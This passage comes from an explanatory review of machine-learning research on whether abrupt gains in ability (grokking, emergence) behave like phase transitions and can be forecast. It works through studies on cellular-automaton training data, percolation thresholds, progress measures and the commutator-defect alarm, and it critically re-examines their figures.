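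One possible translation treats the weights of a network as its rule and the signals passing through it as the cells. Training then changes the rule at every step, so a training run resembles Packard's evolving population more than it resembles an automaton settling down. Another translation treats the weights as the cells and the training algorithm as the fixed rule. The control parameters are then quantities such as the amount of data or the size of each training step, and a whole training run is a single transient. Under the first translation, a researcher would disturb the signals in a frozen checkpoint and look for slow recovery. Under the second, the researcher would disturb the weights and measure how long training takes to undo the change.

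Data and model size are easier to treat as control parameters than training time, because an experimenter can fix them and train each network until it stops improving. This method is the closest to how physicists measured the Domany-Kinzel threshold, and it requires a separate set of training runs for each value. An experimenter can more directly keep the automaton's rule as the control parameter by training networks on the patterns that different rules produce.

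## Neural networks trained on data from simple rules

When training data comes from a cellular automaton, researchers know the exact rule behind it and can check whether a network has learned that rule or only a rough imitation. Such experiments bear on three questions: whether learning a rule involves a phase transition, whether more complex rules teach a network more, and whether the point of change can be computed from the training data. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

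### A learning problem with an exact solution

Grokking occurs when a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The best-known examples come from small networks that learn modular arithmetic. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, built an example simple enough to solve analytically.

Each input is a single number. Positive examples lie above ε and negative examples below −ε, which leaves a gap around zero, and both kinds become exponentially rarer further out. The learner has one adjustable number, b. It labels every input above b positive and every input below b negative, so it makes no mistakes if b lies inside the gap. It trains on N examples of each kind by gradient descent, the same procedure of small downhill steps that ordinary networks use. With a squared-error loss, b changes as

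db/dt = x̄ − b

where x̄ is the mean of all the training inputs. The solution is b(t) = x̄ + (b(0) − x̄)e^(−t), so b settles exponentially towards x̄.

Suppose that b starts too high, above some of the positive training examples. As it falls, it passes the lowest of these examples, x_min, and the training error is then zero. New examples can still land between ε and x_min, however, so the test error reaches zero only when b gets down to ε. The delay between the two moments is

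ln[(x_min − x̄)/(ε − x̄)]

With ε = 0.1, x_min = 0.6 and x̄ = 0, the delay is ln 6, or about 1.8 units of time. If x̄ is 0.09, b approaches the edge of the gap much more slowly, so the delay rises to ln 51, or about 3.9. If x̄ is above 0.1, b never reaches the gap.

The test error while b is above ε is ½(1 − e^(ε−b)). Close to the end this is roughly (b − ε)/2, and b crosses ε at a speed of ε − x̄. If t₀ is the moment of crossing, then just before it

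test error ≈ ½(ε − x̄)(t₀ − t)

The test error falls linearly with training time until it reaches exactly zero. Žunkovič and Ilievski call this a second-order phase transition with a critical exponent of 1, because the error is proportional to the first power of the time left until it reaches zero. Training time is the control parameter, and test error is the order parameter.

The solution also shows that this transition has no critical slowing down. A small disturbance to b decays as e^(−t) throughout training, including when the error reaches zero, so monitoring the variance or autocorrelation of b would reveal nothing unusual. The kink in the error curve comes from the sharp edge of the data at ε, while b changes smoothly throughout. The best available warning is the test error itself, which an observer could extrapolate to zero.

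Not every training set leads to zero error. Because b ends at x̄, the learner succeeds only if x̄ lies inside the gap. For two examples of each kind, the probability of that is

P = 1 − (1 + 2e)exp(−4e)

where e is the effective gap, equal to ε in the plain version. For e = 0.1, exp(−0.4) is 0.670 and P is 1 − 1.2 × 0.670, or about 0.20. For e = 0.5, exp(−2) is 0.135 and P is 1 − 2 × 0.135, or about 0.73. With the narrower gap, four training sets in five never bring the error to zero, however long training continues. More examples raise the probability, because the mean then varies less.

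The effective gap also depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that developers add to the loss. An L1 penalty grows with the absolute size of each weight and an L2 penalty with its square. With strengths λ₁ and λ₂,

e = ε(1 + λ₂) + λ₁

An L2 penalty multiplies the gap, so it has little effect when the gap is tiny, while an L1 penalty adds to the gap. For ε = 0.01, the success probability is about 2% with an L2 penalty of 0.1 and about 21% with an L1 penalty of the same strength.

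In this toy case, a forecaster could compute the learner's final state before training begins, since it is the mean of the data. But the forecaster would not know ε, because they can get only x_min from the sample, and x_min is larger. Whether the run succeeds depends on a property of the full distribution that the forecaster can only estimate imperfectly from a small sample.

The exponent is not always 1. In a second model, the two classes fill unit balls in D dimensions, and the learner separates them with a flat boundary through the origin. The misclassified examples form a cap of each ball, and as the error approaches zero, it is proportional to the time remaining raised to the power (D + 1)/2. In three dimensions that power is 2, so halving the time remaining cuts the error to a quarter. Žunkovič and Ilievski show that the exponent depends only on how the data are distributed near the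 edge of each class, not on the starting weights.

### Learning rule 30

Žunkovič and Ilievski then tested the theory on rule 30, the chaotic elementary automaton. The learner receives a row of cells and predicts the next row, and its error is the share of cells it gets wrong. The learner is a tensor network, here a chain of small matrices multiplied together. It assigns each cell a matrix based on the cell's state. To predict a cell's next state, it multiplies the matrices to the cell's left into one summary and those to its right into another. A linear classifier then combines the two summaries with the cell's current state.

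The way the error fell to zero depended strongly on which parts of the learner they trained.

| Version | Fall of the average test error | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed summaries that contain exactly the two neighbours | A jump of 1/4 | None |
| Fixed random summaries, three examples | Continuous | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Everything trained, no penalty | Continuous | About 2.5 |
| Everything trained, L2 penalty | Continuous | About 0.9 |
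| Everything trained, L1 penalty | Continuous | About 0.7 |

They attribute the jump of 1/4 to the four possible states of a cell's two neighbours. A learner with only a few distinct cases to get right has to improve in steps, so such a jump is weak evidence of a collective effect.

The random summaries also carry partial information about distant cells, which makes the features nearly continuous and brings the problem closer to the ball model. The plain formula (D + 1)/2 can't give an exponent below 1, so Žunkovič and Ilievski used a corrected version, (D + 1 − 2ξ)/2, where ξ describes how steeply the data pile up at the edge. To match the measured exponents, ξ would have to be 1.15, 1.65 and 1.16 in the three examples. Direct estimates from the data gave 1.2, 1.8 and 1.6, which are close in the first two cases but not the third. The derivation assumed that ξ is below 1, so all of these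 values are outside its stated range. Žunkovič and Ilievski also kept only random summaries with which the learner could reach zero error, so these exponents describe successful runs.

When they trained the whole network, they ran it from about 1,000 random starts, lined up the runs at the moment each first reached zero test error, and averaged them. An exponent of 2.5 means that when half the time remains, the error is down to 18% of its earlier value. With an exponent of 0.7, the error is still at 62%, so more of the improvement comes at the end. Regularisation made the change sharper.

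This does not closely match the strict definition of a phase transition. The exponent is not universal, since a small penalty on the weights changes it from 2.5 to 0.7. The change also shows little sign of sharpening with size, since enlarging the matrices from 10 to 40 rows altered the shape of the curve only slightly. The theory has a large-system limit in which the length of the row goes to infinity, but row length has no obvious counterpart in the quantities that AI developers vary.

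The rule 30 runs produced two candidate warning signals: a sudden spike in the training loss, and the effective dimension of the summaries, which measures how many independent directions they spread over. The effective dimension is 2 if two directions share the variance equally, and close to 1 if one direction accounts for nearly all of it.

When the loss spikes, the effective dimension steps up or down at the same time because the network is rearranging its internal representation, so the spike gives no advance warning of the rearrangement. Spikes also occur after the network has reached zero test error, and they briefly bring errors back. Žunkovič and Ilievski suggest that if the effective dimension has risen after a spike, a developer could return to the weights from before it.

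The effective dimension looks more promising when averaged over runs, because it drops significantly just before the test error reaches zero. But the averaging aligns runs by an event whose time is known only afterwards, and the signal is unreliable in single runs. In one run, a simple structure appeared in the summaries while the test error was still high, which would have been a false alarm. The structure later started to dissolve, yet the error stayed below 1%. Žunkovič and Ilievski conclude that structure and generalisation occur together on average but not in every run.

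### Which rules make useful training data

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, asked whether the complexity of an automaton affects what else a network can learn. They trained a separate copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on each of the elementary rules they selected. Each copy received 60 successive 100-cell rows and predicted the row one or five steps ahead. They then froze each copy's internal layers and trained only new input and output layers on other tasks, so that any difference in performance would reflect what the frozen layers had learned from the automaton.

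The study used two reasoning tasks and a chess task. In the easy reasoning task, squares on a grid change colour in a fixed order, and the network has to continue the sequence. In the hard one, shapes change colour, rotate and move at the same time. Nearly all networks eventually mastered both, so the score was efficiency, defined as 1 divided by the number of passes through the training data needed to reach 80% accuracy. For chess, the network predicted the next move in games between strong players, and the score was its final accuracy. An appendix adds the game Nim, with efficiency based on a threshold of 20% accuracy.

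Zhang and colleagues measured each rule's complexity mainly by the number of distinct substrings in its output (Lempel-Ziv complexity). Performance rose with complexity on every task.

| Task | Correlation with complexity | Share of the variation this accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Easy reasoning | 0.73 | 54% |
| Hard reasoning | 0.39 | 15% |
| Chess | 0.44 | 19% |
| Nim | 0.63 | 40% |

Networks trained on class 4 rules, which produce complicated travelling structures, did best on chess. Those trained on the uniform and periodic rules of classes 1 and 2 were on average less efficient at reasoning. Networks trained on three chaotic rules, 105, 146 and 150, also did badly on hard reasoning and on chess. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best training data lie between order and chaos, where they are hard to predict but still predictable.

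The chaotic class as a whole did better than the two simple classes, so the case for a decline at the chaotic end rests on rules 105, 146 and 150. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results to chaotic data being too random to learn from, but every elementary rule fully determines the next row. Rule 150 outputs 1 when an odd number of the three cells are 1, rule 105 gives the opposite output, and rule 146 differs from rule 150 in a single entry of its table. Under rules 150 and 105, any one or two of the cells give no information about the output, and such rules tend to be hard to learn by gradient descent. That difficulty, rather than chaos, may explain most of the weak results.

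Training length is another possible confounder. Zhang and colleagues stopped each run when its validation loss no longer improved, and they found separately that more complex rules need more data to reach that point. Networks trained on complex rules may therefore have done better partly because they trained longer.

One control does support the claim that the networks learn something from the dynamics. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the rows, which preserves the pattern within each row but destroys the history, efficiency on the easy task fell sharply. They also found that networks trained on complex rules put more attention on the last ten rows (a correlation of 0.66), even though the current row alone determines the next. They conjecture that these networks find more elaborate solutions, which transfer better to other tasks. But attention scores only show where a network draws information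 from, so the conjecture needs a more direct test.

The experiment resembles Langton's, but it is about the choice of training data. Each point in the results is one finished network, and complexity varies between networks rather than during a run, so the design could not show an ability appearing abruptly or a signal appearing before it. A developer could use the correlations to choose among data sources, but not to estimate when a network already in training will gain an ability. The correlations are also weak support for the edge-of-chaos hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues cite the 1993 experiment by Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield in its favour, although the rules that evolved there lay almost entirely outside the transition regions.

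### Transformers that infer a rule from examples

In both of these experiments, each network learned a single rule. A harder task is to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few rows of its output and then apply it. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) trained transformers on rows of 20 cells in which each new state depends on five neighbouring cells. There are about 4.3 billion such rules, and none of the test rules appeared in training. Given ten rows, a four-layer transformer correctly predicted 96% of the cells in the next row.

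Before anyone trains a network, a short calculation can give a useful estimate of how much input this task requires. A five-cell rule has 2⁵ = 32 entries, and the transformer can only be sure of an entry if the pattern has occurred in the rows it receives. If patterns turn up at random, seeing all 32 takes about 32 × (ln 32 + 0.58) = 129 cells on average, or 6.5 rows of 20. Burtsev found that accuracy levelled off after eight rows. The calculation does not predict when the ability appears during training.

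Predicting further ahead was much harder. Accuracy fell to 80% when the transformer had to skip one row and below 75% when it had to skip two or three. When given the rule along with the rows, the transformer predicted nearly perfectly up to two steps ahead, but accuracy still dropped to about 75% beyond that, so inferring the rule was not the only obstacle. Burtsev then varied the number of layers in transformers trained to predict four successive rows at once.

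| Steps ahead | Layers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 |

A transformer's layers run in sequence, so its depth limits how many operations it can perform one after another, and each further step of the automaton requires more of them. The required depth therefore follows roughly from the number of steps in the task, and the success of shallower transformers on easier versions is an early sign of the ability. An evaluator who tested only four-step prediction would miss that sign, find poor results from the shallower transformers and good results at ten layers, and might call the ability emergent. Training the network to output the rule as well as the next row raised accuracy on the longest predictions to about 85%, so the required depth also depends on the training objective.

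Ability does not always scale steadily with network size, even when the data come from rules this simple. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) use two-dimensional automata on an 8 × 8 grid whose edges wrap around. A cell's next state depends on its own state and on how many of its eight neighbours are 1, which gives 18 table entries and 262,144 possible rules, including the Game of Life. The network receives eight frames and must generate the next eight. Guo and Liu count a sequence as correct only if all 512 predicted cells are right.

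Before the experiment, they had registered two predictions for standard transformers, and both were wrong. The first was that accuracy on unseen rules would stay near zero, and the second was that it would rise steadily with size. The table shows accuracy on new sequences from rules used in training.

| Layers | Parameters | Mean accuracy | The three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 million | 28.7% | 21.0%, 31.6%, 33.7% |
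| 4 | 0.92 million | 86.7% | 91.6%, 79.0%, 89.6% |
| 6 | 2.9 million | 39.5% | 50.9%, 5.4%, 62.1% |
| 8 | 6.6 million | 54.1% | 5.4%, 86.2%, 70.6% |

Accuracy on unseen rules followed almost the same pattern, at 25.8% with two layers, 85.6% with four, 37.3% with six and 52.7% with eight. The transformers that succeeded had therefore learned to infer rules, not just memorise them. Width increased along with depth, so the table does not separate their effects. Part of the irregularity comes from the two runs at 5.4%, which never learned to use the observed frames. Without them, the means at six and eight layers would be about 57% and 78%, still below the four-layer result. Each size had only three runs, and training just one network per size could have produced almost any curve.

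A run either rose above the floor within its first 18,000 steps or did not rise at all, even when Guo and Liu extended training to 200,000 steps. They also halved the learning rate on one stuck run, but it still did not rise. A short run succeeded and a separate long run with the same seed failed, so the seed alone does not determine the outcome. In this setting, a lack of progress after 18,000 steps is a good indication that the ability won't appear later, but this rule comes from a small number of runs and would need testing on new ones.

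Guo and Liu's strict scoring contributes to the abruptness. If errors were independent, a network with 99% of cells correct would complete 0.99⁵¹², or 0.6%, of sequences. It would complete 60% at 99.9% and 95% at 99.99%, so a modest improvement per cell would look like a sudden gain in completed sequences. Real errors are not independent. A convolutional network with 96.3% of cells correct one step ahead completed 18.9% of sequences on unseen rules. It would have completed almost none if its errors were independent, so they must cluster in certain worlds.

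Model size was not the main obstacle. To infer the rule, a network has to match each observed neighbourhood with the state that followed it one frame later. When Guo and Liu gave every cell's token a copy of its neighbourhood in the previous frame, a two-layer model's accuracy on unseen rules rose from 25.8% to 99.9%. The change added 704 parameters. A specially built transformer with only 2,600 parameters was exact in all three runs. Any model-size threshold measured with the standard design would have been specific to that design, and a small change to the input would have removed it.

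### Computing a threshold from the data

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, went furthest towards calculating in advance when an ability will appear. They trained a small GPT-style transformer on an artificial language in which a grammar fixes the order of the parts of speech and type constraints fix which words can go together, so that, for example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. The standard version has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. Each entity appears in the data with only 15% of the properties in its class, so the network has to infer the other valid pairs.

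Every training step used fresh sentences, so the network had no fixed training set to memorise in full, unlike in grokking. Lubana and colleagues trained it on three tasks: writing a valid sentence, putting scrambled words in order, and writing a sentence that contains given words. They found three phases:

- After about 100 steps, the network produced grammatical sentences.
- At about 1,000 steps, it went from almost never to almost always matching subjects, verbs and objects correctly. Performance on unscrambling and on the given-words task jumped shortly afterwards.
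- At around 10,000 steps, it began to improve at matching entities with descriptive properties. Accuracy had been stuck slightly above 10%, which is chance level with ten classes, and had crept up to about 15%. It then rose to between 30% and 35%, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

The third phase is interesting because the data were limited. Memorising pairs could have taken the network to 15%, or 20% at most, so it could only exceed that by accepting valid pairs it had never seen.

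The general structures were precursors of the narrower skills. The second phase began just as grammatical accuracy first reached its maximum, and gains in unscrambling came slightly after gains in type matching. Someone tracking grammar and type matching would have had a short warning that unscrambling was about to improve, but only if they knew which structures the task requires.

To calculate when the third phase starts, Lubana and colleagues used percolation, the theory of how random links join points into clusters. They treated each entity and each property as a point, and linked an entity to a property if the two occur together in the data. If the data contain "man" with "walk", "man" with "stoic" and "lawyer" with "walk", then a path leads from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic". The network could use this path to infer that lawyers can be stoic, even if no sentence in the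 data pairs the two words. No path leads from "lawyer" to "ring", which occurs only with "telephone".

With few links, the points form many small clusters and most valid pairs have no path between them. Let p be the probability that any given entity and property are linked, |E| the number of entities and |K| the number of properties. An entity has about p|K| properties, and each property leads on to about p|E| entities, so two steps along the links multiply the number of points reached by p²|E||K|. Below 1, clusters stay small. Above 1, a cluster can keep growing until it covers a sizeable share of the graph. The threshold is therefore

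p_c = 1/√(|E||K|)

900 entities and 18,000 properties form 16.2 million possible pairs, and the threshold is about 4,025 links, or one pair in 4,025. In this theory, the control parameter is the share of pairs that have occurred, and the order parameter is the size of the largest cluster. Percolation on the graph is a second-order phase transition, in which the largest cluster grows continuously from zero above the threshold, with an exponent of 1. The change sharpens as the graph gets larger.

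Because training adds links, Lubana and colleagues predicted that the third phase would start after a number of steps proportional to √(|E||K|). To test whether the network follows the graph, they kept the number of entities fixed and varied the number of descriptive properties. If the prediction is right, four times as many properties should double the number of steps.

| Measure | Steps to the transition grow as | Effect of four times as many properties |
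|---|---|---|
| Theory | \|K\|^0.5 | 2 times as many steps |
| Matching entities with properties | \|K\|^0.5 | 2 times |
| Unscrambling descriptive sentences | \|K\|^1.5 | 8 times |

The theory's prediction fits the results for type matching well. When Lubana and colleagues divided the number of steps by √|K|, the transition points for different numbers of properties lined up, and the same scaling held for the probability that the network gave to valid properties. The number of properties did not affect when the network learned the grammar or the matching of subjects with verbs, neither of which depends on descriptive properties. The theory could have failed this test, because its exponent was not fitted to the data.

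The theory failed for unscrambling. The transition moved regularly, but with an exponent of 1.5 that Lubana and colleagues cannot explain. When they doubled the number of entities, this exponent rose to nearly 2, while the exponent for type matching stayed at 0.5. They suspect that the network also has to learn a separate mechanism for reordering words, which interacts with the complexity of the language. A forecaster who applied the percolation formula to unscrambling would have predicted a twofold delay and observed an eightfold one. The formula predicted when the network would learn the underlying structure, but not when it would learn the skill that an evaluator would test.

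Even for type matching, the theory predicts how the transition shifts but not the step at which it happens. The graph needs only about 4,025 distinct links, which even one descriptive sentence per step would supply in a little over 4,000 steps. Training batches normally contain many sentences, so the data probably crossed the threshold long before the network began to generalise at around 10,000 steps. The network may need to encounter each pair many times before that link counts towards the threshold. A forecaster would have to measure this delay in at least one run, then use the square-root law to extrapolate to other sizes.

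The results also do not show whether the network itself undergoes a phase transition in the strict sense. Its accuracy curve bends upwards at the predicted transition point and then rises slowly, but only the position of the bend has been matched to the prediction. A stricter test would measure whether the bend sharpens as the language grows and whether accuracy just above the transition point follows the predicted exponent.

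Applying the method to ordinary text is harder still, because nobody has a list of the entities, properties and links that a given ability depends on. Lubana and colleagues propose starting with the published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, and with abilities that plausibly require a network to combine facts that appear only separately in its training data.

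## Delayed generalisation in small networks and the signals that precede it

Žunkovič and Ilievski designed their solvable learner to explain grokking, first seen in small transformers. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained these transformers to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 90 + 10 = 3. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

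The most extreme example in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" is a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested on the other half. It answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its test answers improved very little until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. The test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, so anyone following it would have concluded that the network was moving away from a solution.

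Power and colleagues had switched off weight decay in that run to show how late generalisation can start. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and on another task it more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes they tried. Having less data also delays generalisation. On a table of permutations, with 25% to 30% of the entries in the training set, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and test accuracy rise nearly together.

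The delay before generalisation can be adjusted. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. But removing the delay doesn't necessarily make learning gradual. In later experiments on modular addition, enough data closed the gap between training and test loss, but both still dropped sharply partway through training.

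### What the network learns during the plateau

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran those experiments for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which they worked out the algorithm inside a grokked network. Their main example is a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The network places the numbers on a circle and adds them as rotations. For a number a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. It combines the values for a and b with the school identity

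cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives every candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves all peak together only at the correct answer. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

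Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful to performance.

From this they built two progress measures, quantities meant to change smoothly before an ability appears. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after the five frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm instead of memory.

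| Passes through the training data | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The general algorithm formed during the long middle phase, while the test loss stayed flat. The loss dropped suddenly when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had interfered with the algorithm until then. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is a gradual process, even though the test score changes abruptly.

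A lead of 8,000 passes would be an excellent warning, but neither measure could have been calculated during training because both need the five frequencies, which come from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues say they have no way to predict when the transition will happen.

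Two of their other measurements do not depend on the final frequencies. The first, the sum of the squared weights, fell smoothly during the middle phase, but weight decay should shrink the weights of any network that has already fitted its data, so the fall may be weak evidence that a general algorithm is forming. The second, how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, whichever they are, rose sharply only in the last phase, together with the event.

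### First-order or second-order

Žunkovič and Ilievski had derived a second-order transition for a learner with one trainable layer, in which the test error falls continuously to zero. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023), Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel studied networks that also learn their internal representation, and found a first-order transition. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), their theory has two competing minima, one for memorising and one for generalising. As regularisation gets stronger, the generalising minimum becomes the more stable one and the order parameter jumps. Their simulations also showed hysteresis, in which the switching point depends on the direction of approach, and mixed phases, in which two phases coexist, as ice and water do at the melting point.

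The two results are compatible because they describe different models. The simplest one-layer model has only one stable state, so it cannot jump to another. When a model can also change its representation, memorising and generalising can be separate stable states, each with its own internal features.

The warning signs also differ. In the one-layer model, the only warning is the falling test error. In the two-layer picture, as in other first-order transitions, slowing down appears only if the network stays in the memorising state until that state is about to vanish, rather than escaping earlier by chance.

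The data and the regularisation normally stay fixed during a run, so the loss surface does too. More training therefore only moves the network across a surface on which the generalising minimum was already the better one. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, which removed the random variation between batches that might have helped the network escape the other minimum, and it still grokked. This suggests that slow drift is a more likely explanation than a chance escape. But a run without noise also has no natural fluctuations whose variance could rise, so a researcher looking for slowing down would have to disturb the weights on purpose.

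The amount of data is a cleaner control parameter than training time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that differ in efficiency under weight decay. Their account correctly predicted two new effects. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data, and in semi-grokking, generalisation arrives late and remains partial. Researchers could use ungrokking to test the first-order claim directly in transformers by lowering the amount of data until a network ungroks, raising it until it generalises again, and checking whether the two thresholds differ. Without such measurements, the first-order result is a well-supported theory of simplified networks, and its extension to transformers is a reasonable guess.

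### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, wanted to avoid long training runs by predicting early which ones will generalise. They had noticed that the loss oscillates in networks that grok, so their warning signal is the energy of these oscillations in the training loss over the first 400 steps, computed with a Fourier transform. After filtering out the slow trend, this energy amounts to the variance of the loss, so the method is related to the variance indicators used in ecology.

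The oscillations have a different origin, though. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ, plain gradient descent with learning rate η (the size of each step) changes the distance x from the minimum to

x′ = (1 − ηλ)x

If ηλ is 1.9, x becomes −0.9x, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands on the other side. If ηλ is above 2, these bounces grow. Near a fold, λ goes to zero, so the factor multiplying x approaches 1 and successive values of x become nearly equal. Variance rises in both cases, but when the network overshoots, the variance comes from directions that are too steep for the step size. Notsawo and colleagues describe the network as moving slowly along the nearly flat floor of a valley while bouncing between its steep walls.

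"Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens" compares a map of early oscillation energy with a map of test accuracy after 10,000 steps, for transformers trained on modular addition over a grid of learning rates and weight decay strengths. The maps look similar. In one illustrated run, the network memorised its data within 300 steps and generalised at around step 7,000, so a correct prediction at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps before generalisation.

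The resemblance between the two maps is not yet enough to forecast grokking. Notsawo and colleagues set no threshold for a warning, and they allow that either a positive or a negative correlation could be informative. They also note that large learning rates can increase oscillations without leading to grokking. Both maps vary with the same two settings, so the oscillations may add little to what a developer already knows from the settings. Comparing runs that share their settings and differ only in the seed would show whether the oscillations provide additional information.

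The label "did not grok" is uncertain as well. Notsawo and colleagues fitted a curve for the time to generalisation under settings known to work, and treated a run as a failure if it had not generalised 1,000 steps after that time. For modular addition, the curve is

t = 1.09 × 10¹⁵ × r^(−7.73) + 1,443

where r is apparently the percentage of the table used for training. It gives about 1,500 steps at 50% and 5,600 at 30%. Yet the illustrated run, also at 50%, took about 7,000. Notsawo and colleagues acknowledge that a run they stopped might have generalised later, and the division example of Power and colleagues had barely started to improve after ten times their 10,000 steps.

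Clipping large gradients to damp the loss spikes delayed generalisation but did not prevent it, so large spikes do not seem to be necessary for grokking.

### The commutator defect

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) makes a more precise proposal. Its method trains the network from its current weights for one step on a batch of examples, A, and then one step on another batch, B. It then restarts from the same weights and takes the two steps in the opposite order. If the gradients do not change as the weights change, both orders lead to the same final weights. Otherwise the final weights differ, much as walking east and then north on a globe leads to a different spot from walking north and then east.

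Let θ_AB and θ_BA be the two end points, g_A and g_B the two gradients at the start, and η the step size. The commutator defect is

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

where the double bars stand for length. Xu reads D as a measure of how curved the loss surface is. With a single weight and quadratic losses of curvature a on batch A and b on batch B, it works out as

D = |b·g_A − a·g_B| / (|g_A| · |g_B|)

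For a = 1, b = 3 and both gradients equal to 1, D is 2. If both gradients shrink to 0.1 and the curvatures stay the same, D is 20. The defect can therefore rise because the curvature changes or because the gradients shrink as the network fits its training data. With the losses used for classification, curvature tends to shrink along with the gradient, which should limit the effect of shrinking gradients on D. Plotting the numerator and the gradients separately would show the size of that effect.

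Xu measures the defect every 100 to 500 steps on five random pairs of batches and takes the median. Xu's rule gives a warning at the first step where this median exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements. The rule requires no test data and no knowledge of what the network will learn, so it can run during training, unlike the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues.

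The tests used two tasks. In SCAN, a network trains on 2,048 examples to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it trains on only 50 strings of brackets to output the nesting depth at each position. Xu counts a network as having grokked when its test accuracy reaches 98% and stays there for three evaluations in a row.

| | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 13 | 16 |
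| Runs that grokked | 12 | 15 |
| Grokking runs with an alarm beforehand | 11 | 15 |
| Step of the alarm | 700 to 3,000 | 200 to 13,500 |
| Step of grokking, in runs with an alarm | 1,700 to 115,000 | 1,200 to 68,000 |
| Lead time in steps | 800 to 112,000 | 200 to 65,000 |

The remaining SCAN run grokked at step 2,500 without any alarm. In Xu's run table, all 15 Dyck runs that grokked have a positive lead, but the text reports 14 and the fitted curve uses 14.

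Much of the lead time depends on how grokking is defined. When Xu dated grokking to the first time accuracy reached 95%, the average lead in three Dyck runs was 800 steps, compared with about 4,700 under the stricter definition. In three SCAN runs it was about 2,000 instead of 5,800. In an extreme case, a Dyck run with a high learning rate, the alarm came at step 900, just as accuracy first passed 98%. Accuracy then oscillated so much that the run met the stricter definition only at step 11,900, so the table lists a lead of 11,000 steps.

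### Does the alarm say when?

Xu fitted a power law to the 11 SCAN runs:

lead = 0.149 × t^1.18

where t is the step at which the network groks. The fit looks excellent, with an R² of 0.990. Xu emphasises that the exponent is above 1, which means that the lead takes up a growing share of the run as training gets slower.

At t = 10,000, the formula gives a plausible lead of about 7,800 steps. Above about t = 39,000, it gives a lead longer than the run. For the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, the lead is about 140,000 steps, which puts the alarm about 25,000 steps before training began. The Dyck formula has the same problem above about 51,000 steps, and the Dyck runs extend to 68,000.

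In the run table, the SCAN alarm always sounded between steps 700 and 3,000, with a median of 1,500, even though the time of grokking varied almost seventyfold. For comparison, the last column below shows the lead for a hypothetical alarm that sounds at step 1,500 in every run.

| Step of grokking | Measured lead | Xu's formula | Alarm always at step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 900 | 970 | 200 |
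| 4,000 | 2,500 | 2,650 | 2,500 |
| 7,000 | 5,300 | 5,130 | 5,500 |
| 16,000 | 14,500 | 13,600 | 14,500 |
| 27,000 | 25,000 | 25,200 | 25,500 |
| 115,000 | 112,000 | 139,600 | 113,500 |

An imaginary alarm set to go off at step 1,500 of every run would also produce an exponent above 1. The formula does better than this alarm on the shortest run and worse on the longest. The alarm's lead is t − 1,500 steps, which is 25% of a 2,000-step run and 98.5% of a 100,000-step run. The lead's growing share of the run is therefore no evidence that the defect contains information about the time of grokking.

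A forecaster also needs to predict the grokking time from the alarm. Under Xu's formula, an alarm at step 1,500 is equally consistent with grokking at about step 4,750 and at about step 29,000. The formula also implies that no alarm can come later than about step 2,400, yet the slowest run had one at step 3,000. Two SCAN runs that differed only in the seed both had an alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

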